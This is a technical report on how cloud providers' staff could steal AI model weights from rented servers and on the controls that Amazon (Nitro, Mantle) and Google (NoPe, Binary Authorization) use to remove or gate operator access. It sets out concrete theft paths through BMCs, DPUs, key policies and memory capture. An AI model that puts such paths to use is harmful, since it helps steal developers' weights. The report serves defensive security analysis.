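# Removing human administrative access to cloud hosts: what insider risk is left to AI model weights

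## Who can reach the weights on a rented server

Cloud providers rent out servers, and their staff have traditionally been able to log in to those servers to install software, trace faults and make repairs. A provider removes this administrative access by rebuilding its systems so that no employee can open a session on a machine, or so that an employee can do so only with a colleague's approval or for a limited time. This matters for artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable models run many of them on rented machines. Some rent from the hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies (here Amazon, Google and Microsoft). Others rent from GPU clouds, which mainly hire out servers fitted with graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The AI developer is the tenant. The host is the physical server together with the lowest layer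 of software that controls it, and the operators are the people the provider employs to run and repair hosts.

The tenant risks theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model works. They hold nearly everything the developer paid for. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited a reported $78 million in training costs for OpenAI's GPT-4 alone, which a thief who copies the weights avoids. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power to run the model, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. The developer's monitoring and usage limits run on its own systems, so they don't apply to the stolen copy.

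### Where the weights lie unencrypted

Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but not during use, because the chip has to multiply the unencrypted numbers. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes them as too immature for the scale and speed of inference (running a trained model). The weights must therefore exist in readable form somewhere on the rented server.

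*AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes the machines a GPU cloud typically buys. A shared storage system holds the checkpoints, which are saved copies of models. Each server has 1 to 2 TB of main memory and about 30 TB of local flash storage, and fetches the checkpoints it needs over an ordinary network. A program on the server's general-purpose processor (the CPU) then loads the model and passes it to the GPUs. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Hazy Research, Stanford, 2025) points out that this program handles the weights in plaintext, so protecting only the GPU leaves them exposed. Readable copies can therefore sit in GPU memory and in the host's main memory. If the serving software keeps a decrypted copy for quick restarts, there is also one in a cache on the local flash, which remains after the server loses power, while the copies in memory soon disappear.

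Confidential computing narrows this exposure by using hardware to encrypt or isolate data in use, so that the host's administrator cannot read it. Without it, the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory", according to *Security Model*, the security documentation of Cohere, an AI developer that sells a protected service.

### Insiders, and three questions to ask of each path

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, extortion, placing an accomplice in a job, and stealing credentials. These can look identical on the host because the commands arrive under a valid staff account. "Insider" here therefore covers an employee or contractor who turns malicious, one who takes a bribe or gives in to a threat, and an outsider who uses a staff member's stolen account. RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who masquerade as insiders.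 Its experts disagreed on much, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. RAND wrote mainly about the AI developer's own employees, whereas a rented server adds a second workforce, the cloud provider's, which the developer neither hires nor vets.

This report compares the paths, and later the providers, on three questions. The first is how many people must act together, because a thief who needs two cooperating employees will find recruiting much harder than one who needs a single administrator. The second is whether the path yields readable weights. An encrypted file is useless without its key, and a remote connection that stops at a login prompt is not much better. The third is whether the path leaves a record that the tenant can see. Providers log much of what their staff do, but a log that never leaves the provider helps the tenant only if the provider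 reads it and passes on what it finds.

### Logins and the layer beneath virtual machines

The simplest way to reach the weights is through a root shell, a session in which a person can type any command with unlimited power over the operating system. On a machine that is serving a model, one person with root access can read the memory of any program, the files in any cache and any key the software has loaded, and so can copy the weights in readable form. That person can also edit the machine's own logs, so the only dependable record is one that the machine has already sent elsewhere.

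Whether operators hold such an account depends on what the tenant rents. A tenant renting bare metal, a whole physical server with no provider software beneath the tenant's operating system, can install its own system and give the provider's staff no account on it. But Patel and Nishball estimate that 70% of GPU-cloud customers want the job scheduler Slurm working on delivery, and whoever installs and maintains a scheduler needs administrative rights on the servers at least while doing that work.

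Other tenants rent virtual machines, whose operating systems run on a hypervisor, the provider's software for sharing out the physical hardware. Because the hypervisor allocates memory, its administrator can read a virtual machine's memory without an account inside it, and the tenant's logs don't record the access. Patel and Nishball note that an H100 server, the standard NVIDIA machine of the time, goes to a single customer anyway. They still favour virtual machines because a provider can move the customer to a spare faster when a server breaks.

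An operator may not need access to the host to reach the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the control plane, the administrative interfaces that a provider's staff can use to shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service, including its security policies. Disabling every login on the host leaves those interfaces open unless the provider restricts them too.

### The baseboard management controller

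Most data-centre servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller (BMC), a chip on the main board that lets staff manage the machine remotely. Large data centres could hardly work without BMCs. GPU clouds use them to monitor temperatures and fan speeds, and to reinstall operating systems over a separate management network. NVIDIA's DGX H100 server uses one.

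In *Lights Out*, the security researcher HD Moore (2026) calls the baseboard management controller (BMC) "an always-on server attached to your server". It has its own processor, memory, flash storage and user accounts. It runs on auxiliary power whenever the server has mains power, so it starts before the host's processor executes any code and keeps running after the host shuts down. A single BMC login lets a person see the host's screen, use its keyboard, turn it on or off, update its firmware and choose what it boots from.

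A baseboard management controller (BMC) works below the operating system. The operating system governs the programs on the host's main processor, but the BMC runs on a separate processor on the same board, and no setting in the host's software can govern it. A command typed through the BMC reaches the host as if it came from a keyboard plugged into the machine.

The separation also explains why a compromise can survive a reinstall. The BMC keeps its software, settings and accounts on a flash chip that the host never writes to, so reinstalling the host's system or replacing its disk leaves them unchanged. A firmware update may also fail to clean the controller, because the update passes through the software that may be compromised. Moore cites iLOBleed, an implant found in Hewlett Packard Enterprise controllers in 2021, which simulated its own upgrade and stayed in place. Industrial Cyber's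 *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* reports that the two US security agencies consider anti-malware tools ineffective against a compromised BMC. They say the same of attestation by a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that signs a report of the software a machine has loaded.

None of this gives direct access to a weights file. The usual route is through the host, and NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes a successful attack of this kind. The company's offensive research team took control of a BMC, used its remote console to change how the host started up, and got a shell on the host without a password. The host's disk was unencrypted, so if a readable model had been cached there, the team could have taken it. If the disk had been encrypted and the key held elsewhere, the team would have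 had only ciphertext. This route also requires a restart, which wipes the memory and interrupts the tenant's job. The tenant will notice the interruption, but it may not look suspicious on a cluster where servers often fail.

Moore cites work from 2019 that found some Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Dell baseboard management controllers (BMCs) could read the host's memory directly, with no software on the host and nothing for its operating system to detect. Those findings cover particular products and do not establish that the BMC in a current GPU server can do the same. A tenant would need to know the board's design to rule it out.

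The BMC does poorly on the three questions. One person with a password can use it. According to the same US guidance, most BMCs do not connect to an organisation's system of user accounts, so passwords are likely to be shared, and the log, which belongs to the provider, may identify an account but not a person. Scale makes this worse. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) points out that thousands of servers in a GPU cloud can share one management network, so one compromised controller may give an attacker access to others.

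### Network cards, updates, keys and hands

Some servers carry another embedded computer, the data processing unit (DPU), which is a network card with its own processor and operating system. In the default mode that NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes for its BlueField cards, all network traffic to the host passes through the DPU first. A stricter mode denies the host's administrator access to the card. Providers value this because a tenant with root on the host then cannot tamper with the provider's network rules. Whoever administers the DPU can also inspect what the host receives, including weights loaded from storage if the tenant has not encrypted them in transit.

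The DPU may reach memory as well. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes a monitoring product that runs on the card and reads selected parts of the host's memory to detect intruders, without any software on the host. The setup instructions in NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service* require the host to turn off its IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory an attached device can access, or set it to let devices through. The tenant's operating system controls that setting on bare metal, while the provider's software controls it beneath virtual machines. Many GPU clouds may have no DPU, since Patel and Nishball advised new ones to leave the cards out to save money.

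The provider can update software and firmware without anyone logging in to a host. Code that it installs in a hypervisor, a BMC or a DPU runs with all the powers of that component, so an insider who slips a change into the release pipeline (the steps for reviewing, building, signing and installing code) can reach whatever that component can reach. The number of people needed depends on how many must approve a release. Tenants can see very little of this. *Bolted*, the design in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), lets tenants inspect the start-up firmware that the main processor executes, but not the firmware inside BMCs, some GPUs and network cards, or storage devices. Altered BMC firmware can also remain on a server when it passes from one tenant to the next, a fault that Eclypsium's *Revisiting Bare Metal Server Security in the Age of AI* describes in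 bare-metal clouds. A common defence, which *Modernizing the HPC System Software Stack* (2020) recommends for supercomputers, is to make firmware writable only through the BMC, so that a user with root on a machine cannot alter it. This is a sound defence against tenants, but it leaves the power to change firmware entirely with the provider.

The storage and key systems together give access to the complete model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a scenario in which an attacker takes over a tenant's administrator account with Amazon. The attacker finds the tenant's encrypted model weights and their key, edits one policy to grant themselves decryption, and reads the weights without accessing a host. The same analysis also allows for a compromise of the provider. A tenant can stop anyone at the provider from editing the policy by running the key service on its own machine, but such a service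 is hard to build securely. Backups kept outside this scheme defeat its protection. This path offers better records than the others because a key service can log every decryption and the tenant can read the log.

Finally, technicians have physical access to the machines. If the tenant encrypted a drive, a technician who removes it gets only ciphertext. A running server is more exposed, since attached devices can read system memory without going through the CPU. *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of attacks on memory, describes tools that capture a machine's entire memory through its expansion slots when the IOMMU does not block them. One person with time alone at an open server might be able to do this. The evidence would be door logs and camera footage, which the tenant does not hold. Cohere lists attacks that need deep physical access as a remaining risk even when confidential computing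 is on.

### How long a copy takes

An insider who can read the weights still has to move them. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 13 minutes at 10 Gbit/s, 2.2 hours at 1 Gbit/s, and about 22 hours at 100 Mbit/s. That size is realistic, since Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured the download of a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot at 958.52 GB. Compression makes the copy faster. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but occupies only about 1.56 TB, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*, because the company stores most of them in roughly half a byte each.

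These times assume that the insider gets the full speed of the link, and the links inside a data centre are faster than any of them. Patel and Nishball give 200 to 400 Gbit/s for a server's ordinary network connection, enough to move 1 TB in under a minute. The management network that serves the BMCs typically runs at 1 Gbit/s per port, so copying 1 TB over it would take hours. A thief is slowed mainly by a deliberate cap on outgoing traffic. RAND includes such a cap, enforced in hardware, in the fourth of its five proposed security levels.

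Large models are also spread across many machines. Yotta Labs (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. With eight GPUs per server, 64 accelerators fill eight hosts, and an even split puts a little under 200 GB of weights in each host's GPU memory. An insider who reads GPU memory would have to do so on all eight hosts without being noticed. However, the split protects only the weights in GPU memory. A server's 30 TB of flash could hold 19 copies of Kimi K3, and if each host caches the complete file, an insider needs to reach only one host. A stolen storage credential that also carries permission to use the key would likewise expose the entire model.

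## Amazon: no login to the host for anyone

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has removed the login from the host servers behind EC2, its server rental service. These hosts run on the Nitro System, hardware and software that Amazon designed. AWS states without qualification that no system or person, including operators with the highest privileges, has any mechanism to log in to a Nitro host, read the memory of a customer's machine, or read a customer's data on encrypted drives. Staff who need to work on a server can only send it commands from a limited set, none of which gives access to customer data.

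The argument for this design is that an attacker who bribes an administrator or steals a password still can't log in to the host, because no login exists, and recruiting more administrators doesn't change that. A company that only forbids its administrators to read customers' memory depends on them to obey and on its own monitoring to catch those who don't. Requiring a colleague's approval is stronger, but a thief can deceive or recruit the colleague.

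Because no one can log in to the host, Amazon's engineers cannot debug some rare faults on the production server. They have to reproduce these faults on separate debugging hardware, at the customer's request and with the customer's help. AWS concedes that this is less convenient but says it forces the company to test more thoroughly before release.

### Moving the provider's software off the main processor

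Before the Nitro System, AWS used a more conventional design in which its software ran in Dom0, a privileged operating system on the server's general-purpose processor, according to AWS's *The Nitro System journey*. AWS broke Dom0 up and replaced it piece by piece. Every type of EC2 machine launched since the beginning of 2018 runs on the finished system, according to the white paper *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* (AWS, 2024).

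The new design puts the provider's software on separate small computers inside the same case. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a server as a main board, which runs the customer's workload, and one or more Nitro Cards plugged into it. Each card has its own processor and firmware, making it in effect a data processing unit (DPU). The cards handle everything that connects the server to the outside: network traffic, drives, and instructions from the rest of EC2. They also encrypt data on its way to storage. The storage and network keys are in readable form only in the cards' protected memory, which neither AWS staff nor the customer's code can reach.

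One card, the Nitro Controller, manages the rest. It stores the whole server's firmware on its own encrypted drive. When the server starts, the Controller verifies its start-up code in stages. If any of that code has changed, the keys for the next stage stay locked and the server is taken out of service before it can host a customer.

The Controller extends this check to the main board through the Nitro Security Chip. At start-up, the chip holds the main processors in reset so they cannot execute anything until the Controller has verified the board's firmware. While the server runs, the chip intercepts every operation on the board's firmware storage. This matters most on bare metal, where there is no hypervisor to keep a tenant with root away from the firmware that the next tenant will use.

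The Security Chip also restricts the baseboard management controller (BMC), if the server has one. The BMC connects to the Nitro Cards over a private link inside the case. Some BMCs could read the host's memory over a fast connection to the main processor. The Security Chip sits on that connection, and AWS can block the connection on production servers. The Controller also verifies the BMC's firmware before the BMC starts, so a firmware implant would have to pass a check that runs outside the BMC.

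The Nitro Hypervisor remains on the main processor. It divides memory and processors among virtual machines and assigns devices to them, including GPUs and Amazon's own AI chips. It has no network software, general-purpose file system, drivers for peripheral devices or shell. The Controller loads a signed copy of the hypervisor from a drive that the main board can read but not write. Someone who exploited a flaw to run code in the hypervisor would lack the usual tools for exploring a machine and could reach the network only through the cards.

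### Components that answer but never call

According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, a component of a Nitro server in production waits for a command, checks it, carries it out and returns a result, but never opens a connection itself. The hypervisor takes commands only from the Controller, over a private channel, and the Controller takes them from the services that make up EC2's control plane. The Controller does not send out its logs or performance figures either, so the control plane fetches them at intervals.

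This makes a theft easier to detect. Software on an ordinary server opens connections all day to fetch updates and deliver logs, so an upload of stolen weights may not stand out. A Nitro component has no legitimate reason to open a connection, so any attempt points to a bug or a compromise, and AWS has designed EC2 to contain it and alert its staff. The rule doesn't cover a tenant's virtual machine, which can open any connection its owner allows, so these alerts won't detect an attacker already inside the tenant's operating system.

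### What an operator can do instead

Maintenance on a Nitro server goes through the Controller's commands. The Controller authenticates each call cryptographically, checks whether the caller has permission for that operation, and logs the call. Each control-plane service has permission only for the operations its job requires, such as relaying an order to start or stop a machine, or collecting measurements. On bare metal, the Controller can also start, stop and reset the main board through the BMC and the Security Chip. AWS has proved mathematically that the code that reads incoming commands contains no memory-safety errors, which can let a malformed message overwrite a program's memory.

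Whether this stops a thief depends on what the commands can do. An operator may be able to issue one without a colleague's help, and the logs go to Amazon, not to the tenant. The protection therefore depends on Amazon's assurance that no command returns readable customer data. AWS does not name the individual commands in its account of operator access, so an outsider cannot check whether any of them leaks memory. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, cites a 2023 outside review in which the security firm NCC Group affirmed AWS's claims about the design, and AWS's service terms, which make the restriction a contractual commitment.

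AWS's *Putting the pieces together* traces what happens when a customer attaches an encrypted drive, which could hold a model's weights, to a running machine. The customer asks EC2 to attach the drive, and the control plane checks the customer's identity and permissions. The drive's key is stored beside the data in encrypted form, and only AWS's key management service can decrypt it. That service does so only if the customer has permission to decrypt and has recently authorised the request. It then encrypts the key again so that only a Nitro Card in the chosen server can decrypt it, and sends it over an encrypted connection. The card keeps the decrypted key in volatile memory while the drive remains attached. Finally, the Controller tells the hypervisor to present the drive to the customer's machine.

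An operator who copied the drive would get only ciphertext, and the drive's key is encrypted twice in transit. If there is a weak point, it is the control plane, which supplies the public key that identifies the server. The walk-through does not explain how the key service confirms that this public key belongs to a genuine Nitro host. If an insider could substitute another one, the key service would encrypt the drive's key for the wrong recipient. A tenant can guard against this by also encrypting the files inside its own operating system, so that the Nitro Card handles only ciphertext.

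### How a patch reaches a running server

Without logins, the main way to change what a host does is to give it new code. Suppose AWS finds a flaw in the Nitro Hypervisor while thousands of hosts are running customers' models. On a conventional fleet, administrators with root might run a script on every machine. AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes what AWS does instead.

An engineer writes the fix. At least one other team member or stakeholder reviews it, as does an experienced EC2 engineer from AWS's Change Management Bar Raisers programme. AWS's independent security team and the EC2 engineers also review the security of significant changes. The code must then pass automated checks that no one can bypass. An automated pipeline builds and tests the software, and halts if any test fails.

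The pipeline then signs the finished software with a private key that only the pipeline can access, and it logs every signature. A dedicated deployment system installs the signed software in waves across Amazon's regions and the separate groups of data centres within each. It monitors the machines and automatically restores the earlier version if they start to behave abnormally.

The update replaces the entire hypervisor on each host while customers' virtual machines keep running, with almost no visible effect on their speed. The server's protections stay on throughout. An AI training run spread over many machines can stall when one of them stops, and AWS presents the live update as a way to avoid such interruptions in its announcement of servers with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs.

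Under the review rules, at least three people, the author and two reviewers, see every change. An engineer who wanted to plant code that copies weights would have to recruit both reviewers or get the change past them unnoticed. This is much harder than it would be for one administrator with shell access, but the protection still depends on people and how carefully they read.

### GPU and Trainium servers

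Most of the Nitro documentation is about servers in general, but Amazon says it also applies to machines with GPUs or with Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Wilson, an Amazon vice president, told an industry conference in 2026 that the design enforces confidentiality across AI accelerators as well as other hardware. The same presentation lists running a model without exposing its weights to operators among the demands of AI.

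The largest models need more than one server, so the claim that no one can log in to the host must also hold for rack-scale systems, in which many servers work as one machine. AWS began offering these in July 2025. *Amazon P6e-GB200 UltraServers now available for the highest GPU performance in EC2* (2025) describes systems that each join up to 72 Blackwell GPUs and have 13.4 TB of GPU memory, enough for eight copies of Kimi K3. AWS runs them on the Nitro System, and says in a press release carried by Zawya that their successor, the P6e-GB300, runs on it too.

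The newest system is the P7, which includes racks of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026) announced its release on 1 December 2026. According to *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026), AWS's chief executive Matt Garman said that the P7 racks use the seventh generation of the Nitro Card. Garman also named Nitro's security as a reason to run NVIDIA chips on AWS, but his remarks about the P7 itself concerned speed and networking, not operator access. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026), also published on 1 December, reported that every EC2 machine runs on Nitro and that AWS built Nitro for zero operator access. This includes the P7 and the Trainium servers that AWS rents through EC2.

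The general statement doesn't explain how AWS controls the rest of the rack. The published Nitro design describes a single main board with its cards and Security Chip. In a Vera Rubin rack, the GPUs sit in many separate servers and exchange data through switches, which are themselves computers that need management. AWS's description of the Nitro components doesn't cover who can administer those switches. AWSInsider (2024) reported that one of Amazon's goals for AI hardware was to encrypt every externally accessible link between devices. A weakness in these links would probably threaten customers' data more than the model, because GPUs that serve a model together exchange mostly intermediate results and each keeps its own share of the weights. When the model is being loaded or trained, however, weights or updates to them may cross the links.

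### Mantle: removing logins from Amazon's own AI service

Nitro keeps Amazon's staff off the host, but it doesn't stop a virtual machine's administrator from logging in to that virtual machine. On EC2 the administrator works for the tenant. Amazon Bedrock, a service that lets customers send requests to models from several developers, runs those models in an account that belongs to Amazon and that the developers can't access. Amazon is in effect its own tenant there, so its staff could hold ordinary administrator accounts on virtual machines with readable weights in memory.

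Mantle, the software that now runs models on Bedrock, closes this gap. In December 2025, AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* explained that Amazon's operators have no technical means of reaching customer data in Mantle. AWS left out every tool that would give a person an interactive session, including Secure Shell (SSH), the standard program for remote logins; Session Manager, Amazon's own tool for the same purpose; and serial consoles, which give text access to a machine even when its network is down. Staff manage the service through automation and restricted commands, and Mantle accepts a software update only after verifying its signature. The parts that handle model weights produce signed attestation reports.

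Mantle was originally the engine behind one way of reaching Bedrock. According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, it now serves both of Bedrock's endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests. Every model on Bedrock therefore comes under the same design. Those models include some of the most valuable in existence, such as the latest GPT and Claude models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which AWS lists in *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock*.

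However, AWS wrote its promise for the people who send prompts, not for the developers who supply the models. AWS says that no operator can reach "customer data, such as inference prompts or completions", and mentions weights only as something that the attested services handle. The lack of any login should also protect the weights, because a thief would need a way into the machines to copy them from memory. But AWS does not describe how a developer delivers the weights, where Amazon stores them before Mantle loads them, or which staff can change the permissions on the key. A thief with access to the stored file and its key would not need to log in to Mantle.

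### The Nitro Isolation Engine: a proof about the hypervisor

Everything above assumes that the hypervisor works as intended. Removing the shell would offer little protection if a bug let one virtual machine read another's memory, or let the hypervisor pass memory to the cards. Testing can find such bugs but cannot rule them out, because it covers only some possible situations. In June 2026 Amazon released a component for which it has a mathematical proof that covers all of them, within stated limits. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* introduced it as part of "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor".

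The existing hypervisor was too complicated to verify. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, it handled scheduling, device drivers and AWS-specific features as well as isolation, and its designers had not planned for a proof. Amazon therefore moved isolation into a small new program, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which sits beneath the hypervisor. The engine controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can use. The hypervisor still decides which machines to create and when they run, but it can no longer access their memory directly. It must send the engine a request for any operation that touches a customer's machine, and the engine checks each request before acting. A bug in the hypervisor alone should therefore no longer expose a customer's data.

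Amazon's team wrote the engine in a restricted version of the programming language Rust and checked the proof with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The models and proofs were about 260,000 lines long in December 2025 (Mulligan 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*) and about 330,000 by the time of release.

The proof covers four kinds of property. The first is functional correctness, meaning each verified operation does exactly what its specification requires and always finishes. The second is the absence of runtime errors that would halt the engine. The third is memory safety, meaning the code never reads or writes outside the memory it should use. The fourth, confidentiality and integrity, matters most for weights because it means no unauthorised party can read or alter a virtual machine's private data.

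The confidentiality proof needs an exact definition of a secret staying secret. Amazon's team used a property known as noninterference. Take two possible states of the server, s and t, that differ only in a customer's private data, and write s ≈ t if an observer cannot tell them apart. Let the engine perform one step, which turns s into s′ and t into t′. The engine preserves the secret if

s ≈ t implies s′ ≈ t′.

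The observer could not tell the two states apart before the step and still cannot afterwards, so the step has revealed nothing about the private data. Amazon Science illustrates a violation with two machines, each with one public and one private register (a small store for a single value). The public registers match at first. Then a program reads the private value and, depending on what it is, writes 1 to the public register. The public registers now differ, so anyone who sees them can infer something about the private ones. A virtual machine must release some information to work with the rest of the system, so the proof allows certain specified disclosures.

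Chong, Dockins and colleagues on Amazon's team, who presented the proof at a 2026 conference on theorem proving, report that it covers the core commands for managing virtual machines, the power controls, some utility commands, and part of the code that responds when a virtual machine makes an invalid memory access. It does not yet cover the management of PCI devices (add-on hardware such as network cards and GPUs) or the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers signals from devices to virtual machines. The proof also assumes that the Rust compiler translates the code correctly and that the hardware behaves as documented. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs.

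By design, the proof covers only the engine on the main processor, not the firmware on the Nitro Cards, which hold the readable storage keys, or the control plane that sends the cards commands. It also applies only to servers with Graviton5, Amazon's general-purpose processor, and the first of these, the M9g and M9gd, have no GPUs. The P7 racks use NVIDIA's Vera processors and so do not run the verified engine. On those machines, which are the most likely to hold a frontier model's weights, confidence that the hypervisor has no flaw still depends on the older hypervisor's small size, its lack of a shell, and Amazon's reviews and testing.

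## Google: no access without a second person

Google's engineers still have ways to reach the machines that run its services, but they can use almost none of them alone. Google's rules target what it calls unilateral access, which one person can use without approval from another authorised person. Amazon removed the login from its Nitro hosts, while Google removed most logins and requires a second person to approve use of the rest.

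The case for stopping there is that a company with this many machines will have faults nobody planned for, and someone has to be able to fix them. In the main public account of its controls, last updated in June 2026, Google gives three reasons why logins to production machines (those that serve users) survived long after most staff had stopped needing them. Engineers sometimes have to debug a fault on the machine where it occurs. Logging in teaches staff how the layers of the system fit together. In a disaster, the tools that normally make changes may be down. The third reason is the strongest. The second is weaker because staff can learn much of this on test machines, where Google still allows logins.

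Automation is also not always worth the engineering work. In *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, Beekley and Bird (2022), two of the site reliability engineers (SREs) who keep Google's services running, describe a set of credentials that their team has to replace at intervals. Automating the job would save perhaps a couple of hours a year, so a person still runs the commands after a colleague approves them.

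### A rule that began with outages

Google developed these controls largely to prevent accidents. *Zero Touch Prod*, a conference talk by Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), lists the kinds of outage they were meant to prevent. In one, an engineer means to shut down a service in an idle cluster but mistypes the cluster's name. In another, an engineer writes a quick script to delete old data and gets a wildcard wrong, so the script runs on every machine at once. The list also includes deliberate damage by an engineer or by someone using an engineer's stolen account. The Zero Touch Prod rule allows a change to production only if automation makes it, software checks it in advance, or a person makes it through an emergency route that Google audits.

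Google's engineers estimated the value of the rule by classifying a sample of past outage reports and extrapolating to the rest. They concluded that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages in scope, and that the savings were well above the cost of adopting it. The talk doesn't give amounts for the savings or the cost, and the estimate comes from the people promoting the project. The estimate covers accidents, so it isn't evidence about theft.

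The talk's other calculation bears more directly on insiders. A healthy on-call rota needs about 14 engineers, so 100 services give 1,400 engineers potentially dangerous access. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. The chance of at least one such outage is

1 − 0.999¹⁴ ≈ 1.4% for one team, and 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 75% for all 1,400.

The same arithmetic applies to theft. Suppose, for illustration, that each engineer has a 0.1% chance of being willing to steal. If one person can do it alone, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the 1,400 is willing. If the theft takes two willing engineers from the same team of 14, the chance is about 0.009% per team and about 0.9% across all 100 teams. Requiring a second person therefore cuts the risk more than eightyfold. However, this assumes that engineers become willing to steal independently of each other and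 that a thief can't trick or pressure an honest colleague into approving.

### The No Persons controls

Google calls its current controls No Persons, or NoPe. They govern access to Borg, the system that assigns Google's software to machines. Every program on Borg runs under a production role, an identity with its own permissions. A member of the role can read, change or delete the role's data and run code with its authority. If a role runs a service that holds model weights, a permanent member could copy the weights.

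NoPe therefore replaces permanent membership with eligibility. An eligible engineer has none of the role's powers until they request temporary membership, which Google calls access on demand, and another authorised person approves it. The membership expires, typically in less than a day. Someone who steals an eligible engineer's account can use the role's powers only if they get a request approved or steal the account while a grant is active.

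The approval step is multi-party authorization. The requester has to give a business justification, and for sufficiently sensitive services it must refer to an ongoing production emergency. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's 2020 book on secure systems, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues explain why the company prefers justifications that software can check, such as a ticket number. If a support worker opens a customer's payment details, a program can confirm that this customer opened the ticket. A program can't do much to check a justification written as free text.

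Even an approved engineer usually works through a safe proxy, a program that accepts a defined set of commands and runs them on the engineer's behalf. Another chapter of the same book, in which Google describes one such proxy, follows a request to stop a job on Borg:

1. The engineer sends the command to the proxy, which logs it.
2. The proxy checks that the engineer belongs to the group allowed to use this tool.
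3. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for approval from a member of a second group.
4. The proxy runs the command and returns the output to the engineer.

The server refuses direct connections except in emergencies, so engineers can't otherwise go around the proxy. Safe commands, such as listing how much memory a job uses, need no approval. Commands that Google considers risky, including those that access or delete data, need approval. A proxy can also limit how fast requests run, which Czapiński and Wolafka present as a way to stop bulk copying of user data. Such a limit would slow a thief who has to move a terabyte of weights.

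Google allows some access to customer data if a second person agrees, whereas Amazon relies on a fixed list of commands. Two conspirators at Google could therefore reach customer data by a route that Amazon says it doesn't have.

Google also audits how often people use these grants, mainly to find missing tools that would let engineers do the same work without the access. Grants for its foundational services, the few on which the security of everything else depends, are so rare that a security team checks each one. Beekley and Bird report that their team's manual access to production fell by half in the year they began enforcing the policy, and that nobody on the team kept standing access they could use alone. They work on privacy and security systems, though, and warn that other parts of Google may follow different processes.

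### How Google cut back SSH

NoPe restricts access to services. Google also had to deal with logins to the machines underneath, which its engineers had traditionally administered through SSH, and did so in stages.

Google began by bringing all the logins under one system of monitoring and authorisation, called HIBA, and released a public version with *Announcing HIBA* (2021). Each engineer's certificate lists the kinds of machine it can be used to log in to, and each machine checks that list against its own certificate, which describes the machine. Because the machine does this without contacting another service, Google's *HIBA* documentation recommends the tool for last-resort logins. Inside the company, both the target machine and a central proxy record every login attempt, and software scans the commands for malicious behaviour.

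Monitoring couldn't be the last stage because, as Google concedes, this kind of detection comes after the fact and an attacker can evade it. Barrett and colleagues add that a knowledgeable insider can trivially get around many tools that record login sessions, and that even a complete transcript can be hard to read.

Next, Google replaced SSH logins with narrow programming interfaces for teams that had used SSH only to run a few known commands or fetch data in a predictable format. Each interface performs a handful of specific operations. Google prefers this solution because it leaves the least room for abuse and produces the clearest logs.

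Other teams can't know in advance which commands they will need, so Google installed a program on their machines that executes any command sent by a proxy run by a security team. The proxy assesses each command by its arguments, the reason given and how often the engineer has made similar requests. If a fault falls outside the team's written procedures, the engineer can still run an unusual command once another authorised person approves it.

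Approving individual commands is a much stronger check than approving a login, which allows whatever the person does next. A colleague who reads a command to copy a model server's memory to another machine can ask why. The check depends on the colleague being able to tell what the command does, and a thief would try to hide the copying inside a script with an innocent name.

### Keeping unreviewed code out of production

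These controls would achieve little if an engineer could write a program that reads the weights and run it on Borg. Binary Authorization for Borg prevents this. Google (2019) said in its announcement that the system had reduced insider risk.

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the process. At least one engineer other than the author must review a change to the source code. A build system that the engineers can't alter then builds the program and signs a certificate recording which source files it used. When someone asks Borg to run the program, its central controller checks the certificate against the service's policy. If the check fails, the controller refuses to start the program or to issue the credentials it would need to reach any data, even if the person asking is allowed to run jobs for the service. Startup settings go through the same review,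 because a malicious setting could make a reviewed program leak data. At least once a day, the system rechecks running jobs and notifies the service's owners of any that break the policy.

Czapiński and Wolafka point out that this isn't enough without the NoPe controls. An engineer acting alone could still shut a service down or restore an old version that passed review but has a security hole Google has since discovered.

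In an emergency, a single developer can override the check and run code that nobody has reviewed. The developer has to submit a justification, and the system saves a reference to the code and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google says that at the highest levels of its controls nobody has unilateral access to foundational services, even in emergencies, so the override alone shouldn't be enough there. The override appears to remain available for other services.

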